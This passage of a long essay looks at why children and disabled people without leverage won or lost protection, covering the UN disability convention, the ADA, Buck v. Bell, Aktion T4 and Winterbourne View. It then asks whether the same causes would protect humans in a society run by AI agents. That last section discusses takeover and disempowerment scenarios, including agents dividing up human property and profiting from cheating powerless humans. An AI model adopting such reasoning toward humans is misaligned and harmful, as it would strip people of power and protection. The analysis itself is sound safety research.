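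The Convention's boldest rule is Article 12, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everybody else. Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. In most countries a judge could declare a disabled adult incompetent and hand all such decisions to a guardian. Article 12 obliges governments to provide any support disabled people need to use their legal capacity. If a woman could not follow a tenancy agreement, someone would explain it to her in simple terms, and she would still decide whether to sign. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention said that governments must replace guardianship altogether. Peru and Colombia have since largely done so for disabled adults, but Canada had already reserved the right to keep some arrangements in which one person decides for another.

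Survivors of psychiatric hospitals campaigned hard for Article 12, because they had known what they wanted and doctors had overruled them. The article is harder to apply to someone who has never used language. The committee says her supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. This is better than ignoring her, since she may clearly enjoy one carer's company and fear another's. But when the decision is about something like heart surgery, the supporter makes it, whatever the law calls it. People who could speak at the negotiations wrote the rule, and it suits their situation better than hers.

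The United States signed the Convention, but in 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of ratifying it. Yet Pettinicchio points out that the ADA had in effect been its model. Some homeschooling parents feared that the UN would interfere. Disabled Americans already had most of these rights under domestic law, so neither side had much at stake, and the parents were better organised.

### Did the people with least leverage do worse?

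The timing of legal protections supports the leverage account less than one might expect. Pennsylvania agreed to educate children with intellectual disabilities in 1971, two years before Section 504 and nineteen before the ADA. But among people with intellectual disabilities, those with the most severe impairments usually waited longest for protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *PARC v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, severely disabled pupils needed a further settlement in 1982 before the state agreed to teach them in schools that other children attended.

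As late as the 1980s, a school board in Rochester, New Hampshire, refused to teach Timothy, a boy with profound disabilities. A specialist had reported that he responded to movement and enjoyed loud music. A federal judge agreed with the board that the federal special education act did not cover a child who could not benefit from education. In 1989 an appeals court reversed this decision and held that the act covers every disabled child, without requiring proof that the child can benefit.

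People left institutions in a similar order. American state institutions for people with intellectual disabilities held nearly 195,000 people in 1967 and fewer than 20,000 by the late 2010s. Those with milder disabilities left first, and by the 1990s most of those who remained had profound ones. The five-year *Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* gives some reason to doubt that this was only because they were harder to house elsewhere. It followed people whom a court had ordered out of Pennhurst, many of them severely disabled, and found that they learned to do more for themselves than similar people who had stayed. Their care also cost somewhat less, largely because staff in small homes, who had little bargaining power themselves, earned lower wages.

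Spending on disabled people is evidence against the view that they won protection through leverage. In surveys by the Job Accommodation Network, a US government-funded advisory service, about half of employers said that adjustments for a disabled worker cost them nothing, and a typical one-off cost for the others was about $300. By contrast, a year in a state institution cost more than $250,000 per person on average by the late 2010s. Services for people with intellectual disabilities living at home or in small homes averaged roughly $50,000 a year, or $2 million over forty years. People who can neither threaten nor repay anyone therefore receive some of the most expensive protection that governments provide. Not all of this money is evidence of concern, since parents vote and the unions of institution staff fought to keep their members' jobs, but custody alone would have cost far less.

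Despite the leverage behind it, the ADA has done less for employment than its supporters hoped. In 2024, about 37% of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had jobs, against about 75% of other Americans that age. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that the employment of disabled people fell after the ADA came into force, perhaps because employers feared the cost of adjustments and lawsuits. Other economists attribute the fall to changes in disability benefits. People with intellectual disabilities do worse still. Only about a fifth of those using state disability services get help to work in ordinary jobs, and some of the rest legally earn less than the minimum wage in workshops. In 2025 the Department of Labor withdrew a plan to end the exemption that allows this.

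A better measure of how secure a right is may be what happens when a court takes it away. The Supreme Court narrowed the rights of three groups between 1981 and 1999.

| What the court decided | Who lost most | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1981: a federal "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities gave them nothing they could enforce | People in institutions | Never made it enforceable |
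| 1984: parents who won special education cases could not recover their lawyers' fees | Schoolchildren and their parents | Restored the fees in 1986 |
| 1999: the ADA did not cover people whose impairments glasses or medicine corrected | Disabled workers | Widened the definition in 2008 |

Parents got their way in two years and disabled workers in nine, while people in institutions never did. Three rulings prove little, and cost may explain some of the difference, since good residential care costs far more than lawyers' fees. Still, the pattern fits the ally account better than the leverage account, because parents won faster than disabled adults who could protest for themselves. Parents of schoolchildren are numerous and easy to organise, whereas many people in institutions had lost touch with their families.

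Protesters with physical disabilities did much to win the Americans with Disabilities Act, and people who could never have joined them have used it to leave institutions. In 1999 Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, two women with intellectual disabilities and mental illness, won a Supreme Court case against Georgia, which had kept them in a hospital after its own doctors said they could live outside. The court held that unnecessary confinement can be discrimination under the act, though a state may take its resources into account.

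### Cuts and lawsuits since 2024

At a 2025 event marking fifty years since the Willowbrook settlement, speakers warned against complacency, according to Disability Scoop's *50 Years On, Advocates Remember Willowbrook* (2025). Two months later Congress passed a budget act that its own forecasters expected to cut more than $900 billion over ten years from federal spending on Medicaid, the public insurance programme that pays for most long-term disability care. Police had arrested 26 protesters, many of them in wheelchairs, at a committee hearing in May, but this time protest did not stop the cuts.

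The act exempts many disabled people from its new work requirement, which is due to start by January 2027, and it does not cut their care directly. However, under Medicaid's older rules, states must pay for nursing homes but can choose how much care to provide in people's own homes, so a state that loses federal money will be tempted to cut home care first. More than 600,000 people were already waiting for such care in 2025, most of them with intellectual or developmental disabilities. Most of the cuts take effect after 2026, so their results can only be forecast.

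Section 504 was also challenged in 2024, when Texas and sixteen other states sued over new rules and asked the court to declare the section itself unconstitutional. Disabled people and parents called the states' attorneys general in large numbers, and early in 2025 the states told the court that they were not seeking to abolish the section. But they continued to challenge the rule that states must serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to them. The lawsuit therefore still threatened people at risk of going into an institution, though no longer most of those who rely on Section 504 for a ramp or extra time in an exam.

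In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Department of Education sent layoff notices to nearly everyone in the office that oversees special education. Parents' groups protested, and the law that ended the shutdown in November reversed the layoffs. Parents with money and time can enforce the 1975 act themselves by demanding a hearing and hiring a lawyer. A child in state care, like Peter Mills, depends much more on whether an official checks that he is in school.

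## Whether protection held for those without allies

A lawsuit got Peter Mills back into school in 1972. Carrie Buck, who also grew up away from her parents, had lost her case against forced sterilisation in 1927. Her foster parents had sent her to the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded after she became pregnant at 17. She later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. The colony, which wanted to sterilise her, judged her, her mother and her baby daughter all to be feeble-minded.

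### Sterilisation in the United States

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to let the colony sterilise Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, argued that if the country could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He also repeated Virginia's financial argument that a sterilised patient could safely leave the colony and support herself. After the operation, the colony sent Buck out to work as a domestic servant.

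Buck's lawyer was a poor ally. According to the legal historian Paul Lombardo, the lawyer had once sat on the colony's board, and he called no witnesses for Buck. The law he was supposed to challenge applied only to people in state institutions, so a family could protect a daughter with the same diagnosis by keeping her at home.

According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had sterilisation programmes. They sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, and North Carolina did not stop until 1977. Most of the victims were poor. Nicole Novak and colleagues found in 2018 that Latina patients in California's institutions were 59% more likely to be sterilised than other women there. In the 1960s North Carolina sterilised mainly Black women, many of whom lived at home and had come to a social worker's attention.

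Sterilisation spread after educated people came to think that heredity caused poverty and crime, which made the patients look like a danger as well as an expense. Cost also helped to spread the practice, and states sterilised more people during the Depression. The main organised opposition came from Catholics, who objected on principle and could protect people where the Church was large enough to bring votes, as in Louisiana, where they defeated sterilisation bills. The one judge who dissented in Buck's case was also a devout Catholic.

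### Whom the Nazi programme killed

Germany passed its own sterilisation law in 1933. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, estimates that 400,000 people were forcibly sterilised under it. She also estimates that the Nazis murdered about 200,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people in Germany and Austria between 1939 and 1945, and at least 100,000 more in occupied Europe.

The Nazi killing of disabled people began with children. In August 1939 the Interior Ministry ordered midwives and doctors to report disabled children up to age three, according to *Historic review*, a history of child neurology in Germany. Three doctors used the report forms to decide which children should die. Officials told parents that their children were going somewhere with the best care and the most modern treatment.

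For adults, Hitler's private chancellery ran a programme that historians call Aktion T4, after its address at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. It sent registration forms to institutions across the country. The forms asked for the diagnosis, the length of stay and an exact description of any work the patient did. They also asked for the name and address of anyone who visited regularly. Psychiatrists who had usually never met the patients used the forms to select whom to kill. Buses took those patients to one of six centres, where staff killed them with carbon monoxide. Some institution directors thought the government was looking for labourers, so they played down what their best workers could do in order to keep them, which put those patients in danger.

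The programme's staff destroyed most of the victims' medical files in 1944. Almost 30,000 of the roughly 70,000 files turned up after 1989 in an archive of the East German secret police (Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs and colleagues, 2005, *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords*). Researchers at Heidelberg sampled 3,000 of them to find out how the psychiatrists had chosen the victims.

In the first results, from a pilot study of 185 files, half of these victims had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and more than a quarter had a diagnosis of "feeble-mindedness". Half had spent about ten years or more in institutions. About a third needed a lot of care and did no work, while nearly half were quiet or did simple tasks. Only 5% did work that the staff regarded as productive. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show why patients were selected, because most long-term patients may have fit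 the same description.

Comparisons with survivors are more informative. *Exclusion of adults*, on the website of a German memorial to the victims, reports that patients' ability to work was decisive and that the heritability of their illness made no practical difference. This is surprising in a programme that grew out of eugenics, but it fits an agreement between two of the organisers, which JewishGen quotes, to kill everyone who could not do productive work even inside an asylum. JewishGen contrasts this agreement with the view of several eminent historians that the killers selected by heredity and did not care about saving money.

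| Patients | What happened to them | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled war veterans | The programme could defer them at first | Soldiers' morale and public opinion |
| Productive, independent workers | They survived most often | Usefulness |
| Patients who wove mats or glued bags | They were at high risk | Usefulness, by a strict standard |
| Bedridden or restless patients | They survived less often | The cost of care |
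| Jewish patients | The programme killed them for their descent, usually without assessing them individually | Racial ideology |

Children's files show a similar pattern. Bremer (2025), in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer*, compared young people whom the programme took from one institution with others there who survived. Whether doctors thought a child could be educated mattered most for children up to ten. For those aged eleven to twenty-one, the main factor was how well they worked, almost regardless of how they behaved. The younger children survived if they might become useful, as one would expect if a state protects children only as an investment. Bremer warns that one institution may not represent the whole country.

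Usefulness is a weak form of bargaining power, however. A patient who dug potatoes well could not ask for anything in return, and one who refused to work was recorded as unwilling, which counted against him. The leverage account correctly predicts who was safest, but even these patients could lose that safety when the next form was filled in.

### Relatives and the bishop

The importance of relatives is less clear. The historian Götz Aly argued that the question about visits was meant to identify patients whose families would make trouble, and that patients with attentive families had a better chance of surviving. *Exclusion of adults* does not list visits among the main criteria. Hinz-Wessels and colleagues describe the case of Gertrud R., whom the programme killed two months after her husband, a retired senior official, divorced her. They suggest that his turning away from her may have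 contributed to her selection.

After one woman's death, a relative asked for her jewellery. He kept writing when officials claimed there was none, and so did the families of two other women. The officials running the killing programme were so afraid of attention that they called in the criminal police, who checked 56 jewellers, dentists, pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. One family got 50 Reichsmarks for a missing silver handbag. Relatives had some power over the killers, but most learned what was happening too late to save anyone.

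The programme sent families false causes of death. Some were told that a relative whose appendix had already been removed had died of appendicitis. Rumours spread, and families and clergy complained. In February 1941 people in the Bavarian village of Absberg wept and protested openly as buses took away residents of a Catholic home.

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, described the killings from the pulpit. He called them murder and said he had reported them to the authorities as a crime. He also warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, his listeners would not be safe once they were old and frail, nor would soldiers who came home crippled. The charge of murder appealed to the patients' own standing, while the warning was aimed at people with sons at the front, who had reason to oppose the killings for their own and their families' safety.

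People copied Galen's sermon and passed it on. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang him, but Goebbels feared losing the support of Catholics in the region during the war. Less prominent people had no such protection, and in 1943 the regime beheaded three priests in Lübeck for offences that included circulating his sermons.

Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings on 24 August 1941. The Conversation (2023) attributes the halt to the programme having reached its quota of 70,000, and Bremer's final total of 70,273 is consistent with this. But the planners in Berlin stayed ready to resume, which they would hardly have done if they had finished. More recent research gives greater weight to falling morale, as the invasion of the Soviet Union slowed and British bombers reached more German cities. On this view, Galen mattered because he spoke when discontent most threatened the government.

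The halt protected the remaining patients only briefly. Doctors and nurses went on killing until 1945 with starvation diets and overdoses, in scattered institutions where each death could pass for natural. They also began killing people from old-age homes and workhouses. From 1943 the authorities moved patients out of cities at risk of bombing, often far from their families, and many died in institutions chosen for killing. Protest had led the regime to hide the deaths better, and no public outcry on the scale of 1941 followed.

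### Was it the cost?

According to a statistical report that American troops found at one of the killing centres, the 70,273 deaths would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. That is about 1,260 a year for each victim and less than 90 million a year in total, which is less than Germany was spending on the war each day by 1941. Cost alone cannot explain why the government built gas chambers. The organisers must already have given the patients' lives almost no weight. In 1920, well before Hitler came to power, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a defence of killing what they called "ballast existences".

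In occupied France, many asylum patients starved even though there was no programme to murder them. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen estimates that about 45,000 died of hunger and its effects during the war. Official rations were too small to live on, and people outside the asylums made up the difference on the black market or through relatives in the country. Patients who had lost touch with their families got no food parcels and were especially at risk. Late in 1942 the government granted asylums extra food after psychiatrists pressed for it.

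Each explanation accounts for part of this. Costs rose in both countries, and patients without allies were in more danger. But only German officials set out to kill them, because the people in charge had come to believe that such lives were worthless. Many ordinary Germans still felt concern for the weak, but the officials and most of the doctors, whose concern would have made a difference, did not.

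### Closed wards and children in care

Parents at Willowbrook could see the wards, but at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities and autism, staff kept visiting families away from the rooms where patients lived. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff slapping patients and dragging them across the floor. A senior nurse had already warned the regulator, which did not act. The health service was paying an average of about £3,500 a week for each patient, so the abuse was not due to a shortage of money. The public did not think such treatment acceptable, and courts convicted eleven members of staff. But no one with a stake in the patients had been able to see the ward. The government promised to move people out of such hospitals by 2014, but public concern did not secure enough money for homes elsewhere, and about 2,000 people were still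 in the hospitals ten years later.

Ireland's industrial schools held children whom courts had sent there, often because their parents were poor. Catholic orders ran most of the schools. A state commission reported in 2009 that harsh beatings had been routine and that sexual abuse had been endemic in the boys' schools. The state paid the orders for each child, which gave them a reason to keep their places full, and the education department was too deferential to the orders to inspect the schools properly. Many of the children had parents who loved them, but a labourer's complaint counted for little against a religious order. Ireland professed great respect for the family, and these children went unprotected more because their allies lacked power than because the country lacked moral belief.

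The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared foster children with other children on Medicaid in five states in 2008. Medicaid covered both groups, but doctors prescribed psychiatric drugs to the foster children at 2.7 to 4.5 times the rate for the others. Foster children have more mental health problems, which explains some of the gap. But a parent may also notice that a drug is making a child drowsy and ask the doctor to stop it, while a child who has moved through three foster homes may have nobody who remembers how she was before.

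### Working teenagers and migrant children

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, counted 28 American states that considered bills to weaken their child-labour rules between 2021 and early 2024. Twelve had passed them, and Florida and Indiana passed further laws later in 2024. Arkansas stopped requiring employers to get a state permit, with proof of age and a parent's consent, before hiring children under sixteen. Iowa let fourteen-year-olds work later in the evening and do some jobs that federal rules prohibit for them.

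Restaurants and other employers were short of workers after the pandemic, so limits on teenage work cost them more. Children's allies were also weaker than in 1938, since only about 6% of private-sector workers now belong to a union. The belief that children need protection had changed less. Supporters of the bills to loosen child labor laws said that parents should decide whether a teenager works, and hardly any of them proposed sending young children back to factories. Most of the changes affected teenagers whose parents could still stop them from working.

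In 2023 the journalist Hannah Dreier reported in the *New York Times* that migrant children who had arrived without their parents were working in slaughterhouses and factories and on roofs across the United States, in breach of laws still in force. Only about a third of those the government released went to live with a parent. Many owed money to smugglers or to the adults who had taken them in. Over two years, officials who called a month after release to check on the children failed to reach more than 85,000 of them. A child who complains about an employer may also bring immigration officers to her relatives' home.

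That year the Labor Department fined a cleaning company $1.5 million for employing 102 children, some as young as thirteen, on night shifts in slaughterhouses. The fine was about $15,000 a child, the most the law then allowed. Across all industries, the department found 5,792 children working illegally in the 2023 financial year, 88% more than in 2019, and 4,030 the year after. These figures depend on how hard inspectors look, so the fall may not mean that fewer children were working illegally.

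The reporting led several states to raise their penalties, although the children had no votes and few voters knew any of them. As at Winterbourne View, people cared once they knew, but nobody close to the children had been in a position to tell the public.

### Does moral concern grow or move?

All these cases are consistent with concern for the weak growing over time, with setbacks. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, doubts that it grows at all. He argues that people count the groups that have gained moral standing and forget those that have lost it, often because they no longer think the lost groups exist or matter. The ancients devoted an enormous share of their concern to gods, sacred places and dead ancestors. Today a developer can build over a shrine, and courts set aside the wishes of the dead when these become inconvenient.

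Gwern accepts that people who stop believing in a god have changed their minds about facts rather than morals, but he uses this distinction to argue against the idea of progress. He borrows an example from C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that we deserve no credit for sparing witches if we spare them only because we think there are none. Gwern likewise suspects that the United States stopped executing traitors because no traitor could now get it invaded, and that it would start again under a real threat. Buchanan and Powell also expect inclusion to shrink in hard times, though they think the gains are real while they last.

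Gwern's religious examples support the leverage account more than he acknowledges. People made sacrifices to gods they believed could ruin a harvest, and neglected those gods once they stopped fearing them. Sacred snakes and cattle had a god as their patron, so they lost a powerful ally when people stopped fearing that god.

Infanticide is harder to fit into any trend. Rome's Twelve Tables told fathers to kill a severely deformed newborn at once. Later emperors banned infanticide, but the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people ignored the ban. Historians disagree about how common it was in Greece. Gwern cites one estimate that Athenians may have exposed up to 20% of baby girls and another that the figure was at most a few per cent. Modern law treats killing a newborn as murder, which seems a clear gain for people with no power. The Netherlands, however, lets doctors end the life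 of a newborn who is suffering unbearably and without hope, if the parents agree. Supporters see this as mercy for the child's own sake, while some disabled people see it as a judgment that lives like theirs are not worth living.

People disagree about whether abortion denies anyone protection. Those who think a fetus has the standing of a child see millions of abortions a year as the largest exclusion of powerless beings in the modern world, and think legal abortion cancels much of the progress elsewhere. Others think a fetus lacks that standing, at least early in pregnancy, so no one has been excluded and legal abortion is a gain in respect for women, whose decisions used to be overruled. Gwern points out that the moral circle hasn't expanded steadily on either view, since the rules on abortion have gone back and forth for more than two thousand years.

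Denmark has offered prenatal testing for Down syndrome to every pregnant woman since 2004, and more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis choose an abortion. Only 18 children with Down syndrome were born there in 2019. Some critics object to all abortion. Others, such as the bioethicist Adrienne Asch, supported a woman's right to end a pregnancy but thought that doing so because of a disability treats one trait as if it were the whole person. Defenders of the practice answer that a couple can decide not to raise a disabled child without thinking less of disabled people, just as a woman can take folic acid to prevent spina bifida without insulting anyone who has it. They add that people with Down syndrome now get schooling and heart surgery that earlier generations were denied, and live decades longer. Both sides have reason to watch whether that support lasts as fewer families campaign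 for it.

### The groups nobody recorded

Gwern's complaint about omitted cases also applies to the history of child and disability protection. Suppose that twenty groups had no leverage and that five of them found protectors. Protectors start societies, print reports and keep archives, so historians know about all five. If they know about only three of the other fifteen, they will see eight groups, five of them protected, and conclude that powerless groups usually find help, although only five of the twenty did.

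The Nazis' disabled victims were nearly forgotten. Most of their files are gone, and many families were too ashamed to mention them. Other persecuted groups had survivors' organisations that pressed for compensation. West Germany's main compensation law excluded people the Nazis had sterilised, and from the 1980s the state offered them a single payment of 5,000 marks without admitting any legal duty to pay. The German parliament did not formally recognise them, or the disabled people the Nazis killed, as victims of Nazi persecution until January 2025.

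The records are also biased in the opposite direction, because a scandal at a hospital gets into the newspapers, while a decent home that runs for thirty years without one leaves little behind except its accounts. Counting scandals would therefore make the treatment of people without allies look worse than it is. A fairer test would start with everyone who lacked leverage at a certain date, such as all the children in one county's workhouses in 1850, and follow each of them whether or not a reformer ever came. Historians have done this for a few institutions, but for most groups without power, nobody at the time listed the members.

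## Whether the causes that protected weak humans would operate among AI agents

Every group in this history was weak in a society run by other humans. Some AI researchers now ask what would happen to people if humans no longer ran society. If AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, came to do most of the work and hold most of the power, they would trade, cooperate and compete with one another over long periods. Humans would depend on agents they could neither threaten nor repay, roughly as children and disabled people depend on other adults.

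Humans in an AI society would be only loosely analogous to children and disabled people in a human one. They could still speak, organise and give evidence, so their abilities would be closer to those of the disabled protesters on the Capitol steps than to those of a man who has never spoken. But they would be less well connected than that man, because his sister may be a senator, while a human's relatives would all be humans and just as weak. The closest match is Hume's imagined species, which lives among much stronger beings and has no relatives among them.

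Power might also shift in two steps. First, the people who own or command AI systems could become very powerful while everyone else loses leverage. AI agents might then take over from those people later, or never. After the first step, the powerful would still be humans with children and ageing parents, so several of the causes that protected weak humans in the past could still influence them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

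*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is mainly concerned with the first step. It supposes that companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job better and more cheaply than a person. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits (G in the accounting rule) and can remove a government by voting or revolting (R). Once machines do the work, G falls to almost nothing, and R falls too if machines also do the policing.

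Drago and Laine's evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens' work. Such a state gains little by educating people it doesn't need, and many of these states neglect them, though the record is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-lived autocrats, and later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

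Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state to prevent a revolt, which was a credible threat. This does little to reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler who spends money out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Acemoglu and Robinson's model centres on the same problem. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt hopeless. They think AI would weaken a state's interest in its people more than oil does, because an oil state still needs some workers to extract the oil and knows the oil will run out.

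A common reply is that people will always want human teachers, nurses and priests. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want a human teacher, but ask who would pay her when the parents have lost their jobs and the state no longer gains anything from an educated workforce.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend most of it on things people want. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Police and soldiers are citizens too, and can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI systems take over these jobs because they do them better, people lose influence without anybody planning it.

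The history of disabled people suggests that the need for human staff to carry out orders was never a very strong safeguard for the weak. Aktion T4, the Nazi programme of killing disabled people, depended on midwives, doctors and nurses at every stage, and enough of them complied. Human staff protect the victims of an order only if they sympathise with the victims or fear becoming victims themselves.

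The argument also assumes that nothing stops the machines from spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technical progress. Millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote would have good reason to interrupt that progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This may well happen, but southern mill owners also had money and influence, and they only delayed a federal child-labour law.

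### The people whom states already support

Drago and Laine's claim about motives is too strong. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work nobody values highly, including destitute, disabled and elderly people, and that no law of nature prevents such payments from continuing indefinitely. American spending on people with profound intellectual disabilities is the best example, since neither tax revenue from them nor fear of them can explain it.

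The usual reply is that voters and relatives support these people. Old people vote in large numbers. According to The New York Times' *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* (2026), the federal government spends six or seven dollars on them for every dollar it spends on children, even though children are the better investment. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because states and local taxpayers pay for most schooling, but votes surely explain part of it. People with profound disabilities have parents who vote. Those who had lost touch with their families did worse in American institutions and much worse in wartime France.

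Both sides are partly right. At the first step, the owners of AI companies, like other people, would have elderly parents and children with disabilities, and many would hold the moral beliefs of the society they grew up in. Norway is an encouraging example because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. At the second step, no parent of a human would have any power, so protection would depend on what the AI agents valued.

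Epoch AI also describes how such payments can sustain themselves. If a rich man evades his taxes, courts that other taxpayers already fund will pursue him. This is close to Vanderschraaf's model, in which people who share with the helpless also punish those who don't. Both accounts have the same weakness, which is that AI agents could run an equally stable system of taxes and courts that gave humans nothing.

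Public support can also give the state power over the people it supports. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes depends on its citizens, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. A universal income would feed people who had lost their jobs, but they would lose their leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them. Residents of Willowbrook also lived on public money, and it did not protect them from neglect.

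### What competition among AI agents might produce

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks competition among AI agents might lead them to develop something like human moral values, much as unrelated animals have separately evolved cooperation. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he considered a world with a vast number of competing AI systems and no single ruler. He doubts that such competition would eliminate every value except the drive to grow, as many writers expect, because human values also came out of harsh competition. A group whose members help one another beats the same number of individuals fighting alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty, and also anger at cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and charity.

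He is careful to say that this happens only under certain conditions, and lists six.

| Condition | Why cooperation needs it | How AI agents might differ from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Several agents together can restrain any one of them | One agent could grow stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from dealing with others | Without them, one side's gain is the other's loss | An agent with a single goal has less to trade |
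| A need to prevent cheating | Many moral rules are defences against cheats | Agents that can read one another's minds may not need the rules |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | They may remember more, and for longer |
| Good communication | Agents have to be able to reach agreements | They might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Fixed rules such as "do not steal" save working out each case | They may be able to work out each case |

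AI agents could therefore cooperate with one another better than humans do. They might merge, or send out copies of themselves instead of hiring subordinates who could betray them. But the first condition matters most for humans, and Millidge calls it "super important". The strongest agent can still lose to a coalition, so it has reason to bargain. If it has a strength of 10 and fifty others have a strength of 1 each, any eleven of the others can defeat it. A human with a strength of 0.001 would make no difference to that fight, so the eleven have no reason to offer him anything for joining.

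The other agents might still defend a human to stop the strongest agent from growing. If seizing all human property would raise its strength from 10 to 60, it could then defeat the other fifty together, so they would have good reason to prevent the seizure. Small countries have sometimes survived between large ones in this way. But Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves in the eighteenth century by dividing Poland, and the agents could divide human property just as evenly.

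Memory and reputation also fail to protect someone who cannot refuse or retaliate and whom no one else will defend. Suppose an agent earns 3 a month by dealing honestly with another agent, but could make 5 once by cheating it, after which the victim would never deal with it again. If the agent values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 5. But the agent could take 5 every month from a human in that position, which is worth 50.

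One reader of the talk asked whether competition had produced kindness only among humans of similar power, and mentioned what humans have done to other animals. Millidge had already conceded that competition does not always lead to good results, and that agents might cooperate very widely without including humans.

Another reader questioned whether cooperation of this kind amounts to kindness. Most people have habits that they drop when something works better, as a woman may change her calendar when a colleague shows her an improved one. Similarly, an agent that is friendly because friendliness benefits it, whether from habit or calculation, will stop once the benefit ends. Real friendship means caring about the friend. In the terms used for human history, the talk explains how G and R could sustain good behaviour among AI agents, but leaves open whether those agents would have any W for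 humans.

### Whether kindness can survive when it costs something

Even if some AI agents cared about humans, less scrupulous rivals might outcompete them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem at a workshop in July 2025, under the title "Can Goodness Compete?". According to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), he distinguished it from competition that hurts everybody, such as an arms race. All sides in an arms race would be better off with fewer weapons, so they share a reason to make an agreement, even if reaching one is difficult.

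Values that put their holders at a disadvantage are a harder case. Carlsmith doubts that good agents can always copy whatever makes bad agents successful and then use the gains for better things, as some optimists assume. A good agent may refuse to lie, or may have fragile humans to protect. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* mentions his extreme example of "locusts", agents that want only to use up resources and multiply as fast as possible. Nobody can offer locusts a deal to slow down, because they want nothing else.

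How far competition would disadvantage AI agents that care for humans depends on whether the cost of care grows with their resources. Suppose two groups of agents start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends enough on humans to reduce its growth to 9%. After a hundred years the caring group has about 29% of the total, and after five hundred years about 1%. If each group instead starts with 100 units of resources and care costs a fixed 1 unit a year, the cost soon becomes trivial relative to the caring group's resources, and its share of the total settles at about 47%.

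The second assumption could fail even though a human needs only so much food. Kulveit and colleagues point out that humans and machines would want some of the same land, energy and raw materials. If a wheat field could hold solar panels for a data centre, the cost of leaving it to humans is the value of what the data centre would have produced, and this rises as the AI economy grows. Medical care and entertainment could still become very cheap.

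Two other speakers at the workshop disagreed about whether competition has this effect on states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist who works with Allan Dafoe, argued that a state's institutions affect both its people's welfare and its ability to compete with rivals. States with weak institutions lose wars and markets, so over time the states that survive are the competitive ones, whether or not their people live well. A new technology can therefore make people worse off by making harsher states more competitive. Schaeffer wrote in his notes that he couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

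Drago and Laine summarise an example of this from MacInnes's work. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated both the battlefield and everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, so power spread more widely and inequality fell. This suggests that ordinary people, who gained when armies needed them, could lose those gains if that need ends.

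Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied directly to MacInnes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. One possible reason is that if one of two states cuts welfare to buy weapons, the other can do the same, leaving both with poorer citizens and neither with an advantage. Each may therefore hold back. Among twenty states, it is harder to know which one to respond to, and a few ruthless states can force the rest to follow.

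Patell shows that competition need not destroy welfare, but the argument is little reassurance about an AI society with a vast number of competitors. It also shows only that a good outcome would be stable once states had reached it, not that they would reach it. The history of child labour is a better precedent, because a federal law eventually bound every American state at once and none could undercut the others. But that law had voters behind it who could compel the mill owners, and nobody yet knows who would have that power over AI agents.

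### Family, childhood and the fear of becoming weak

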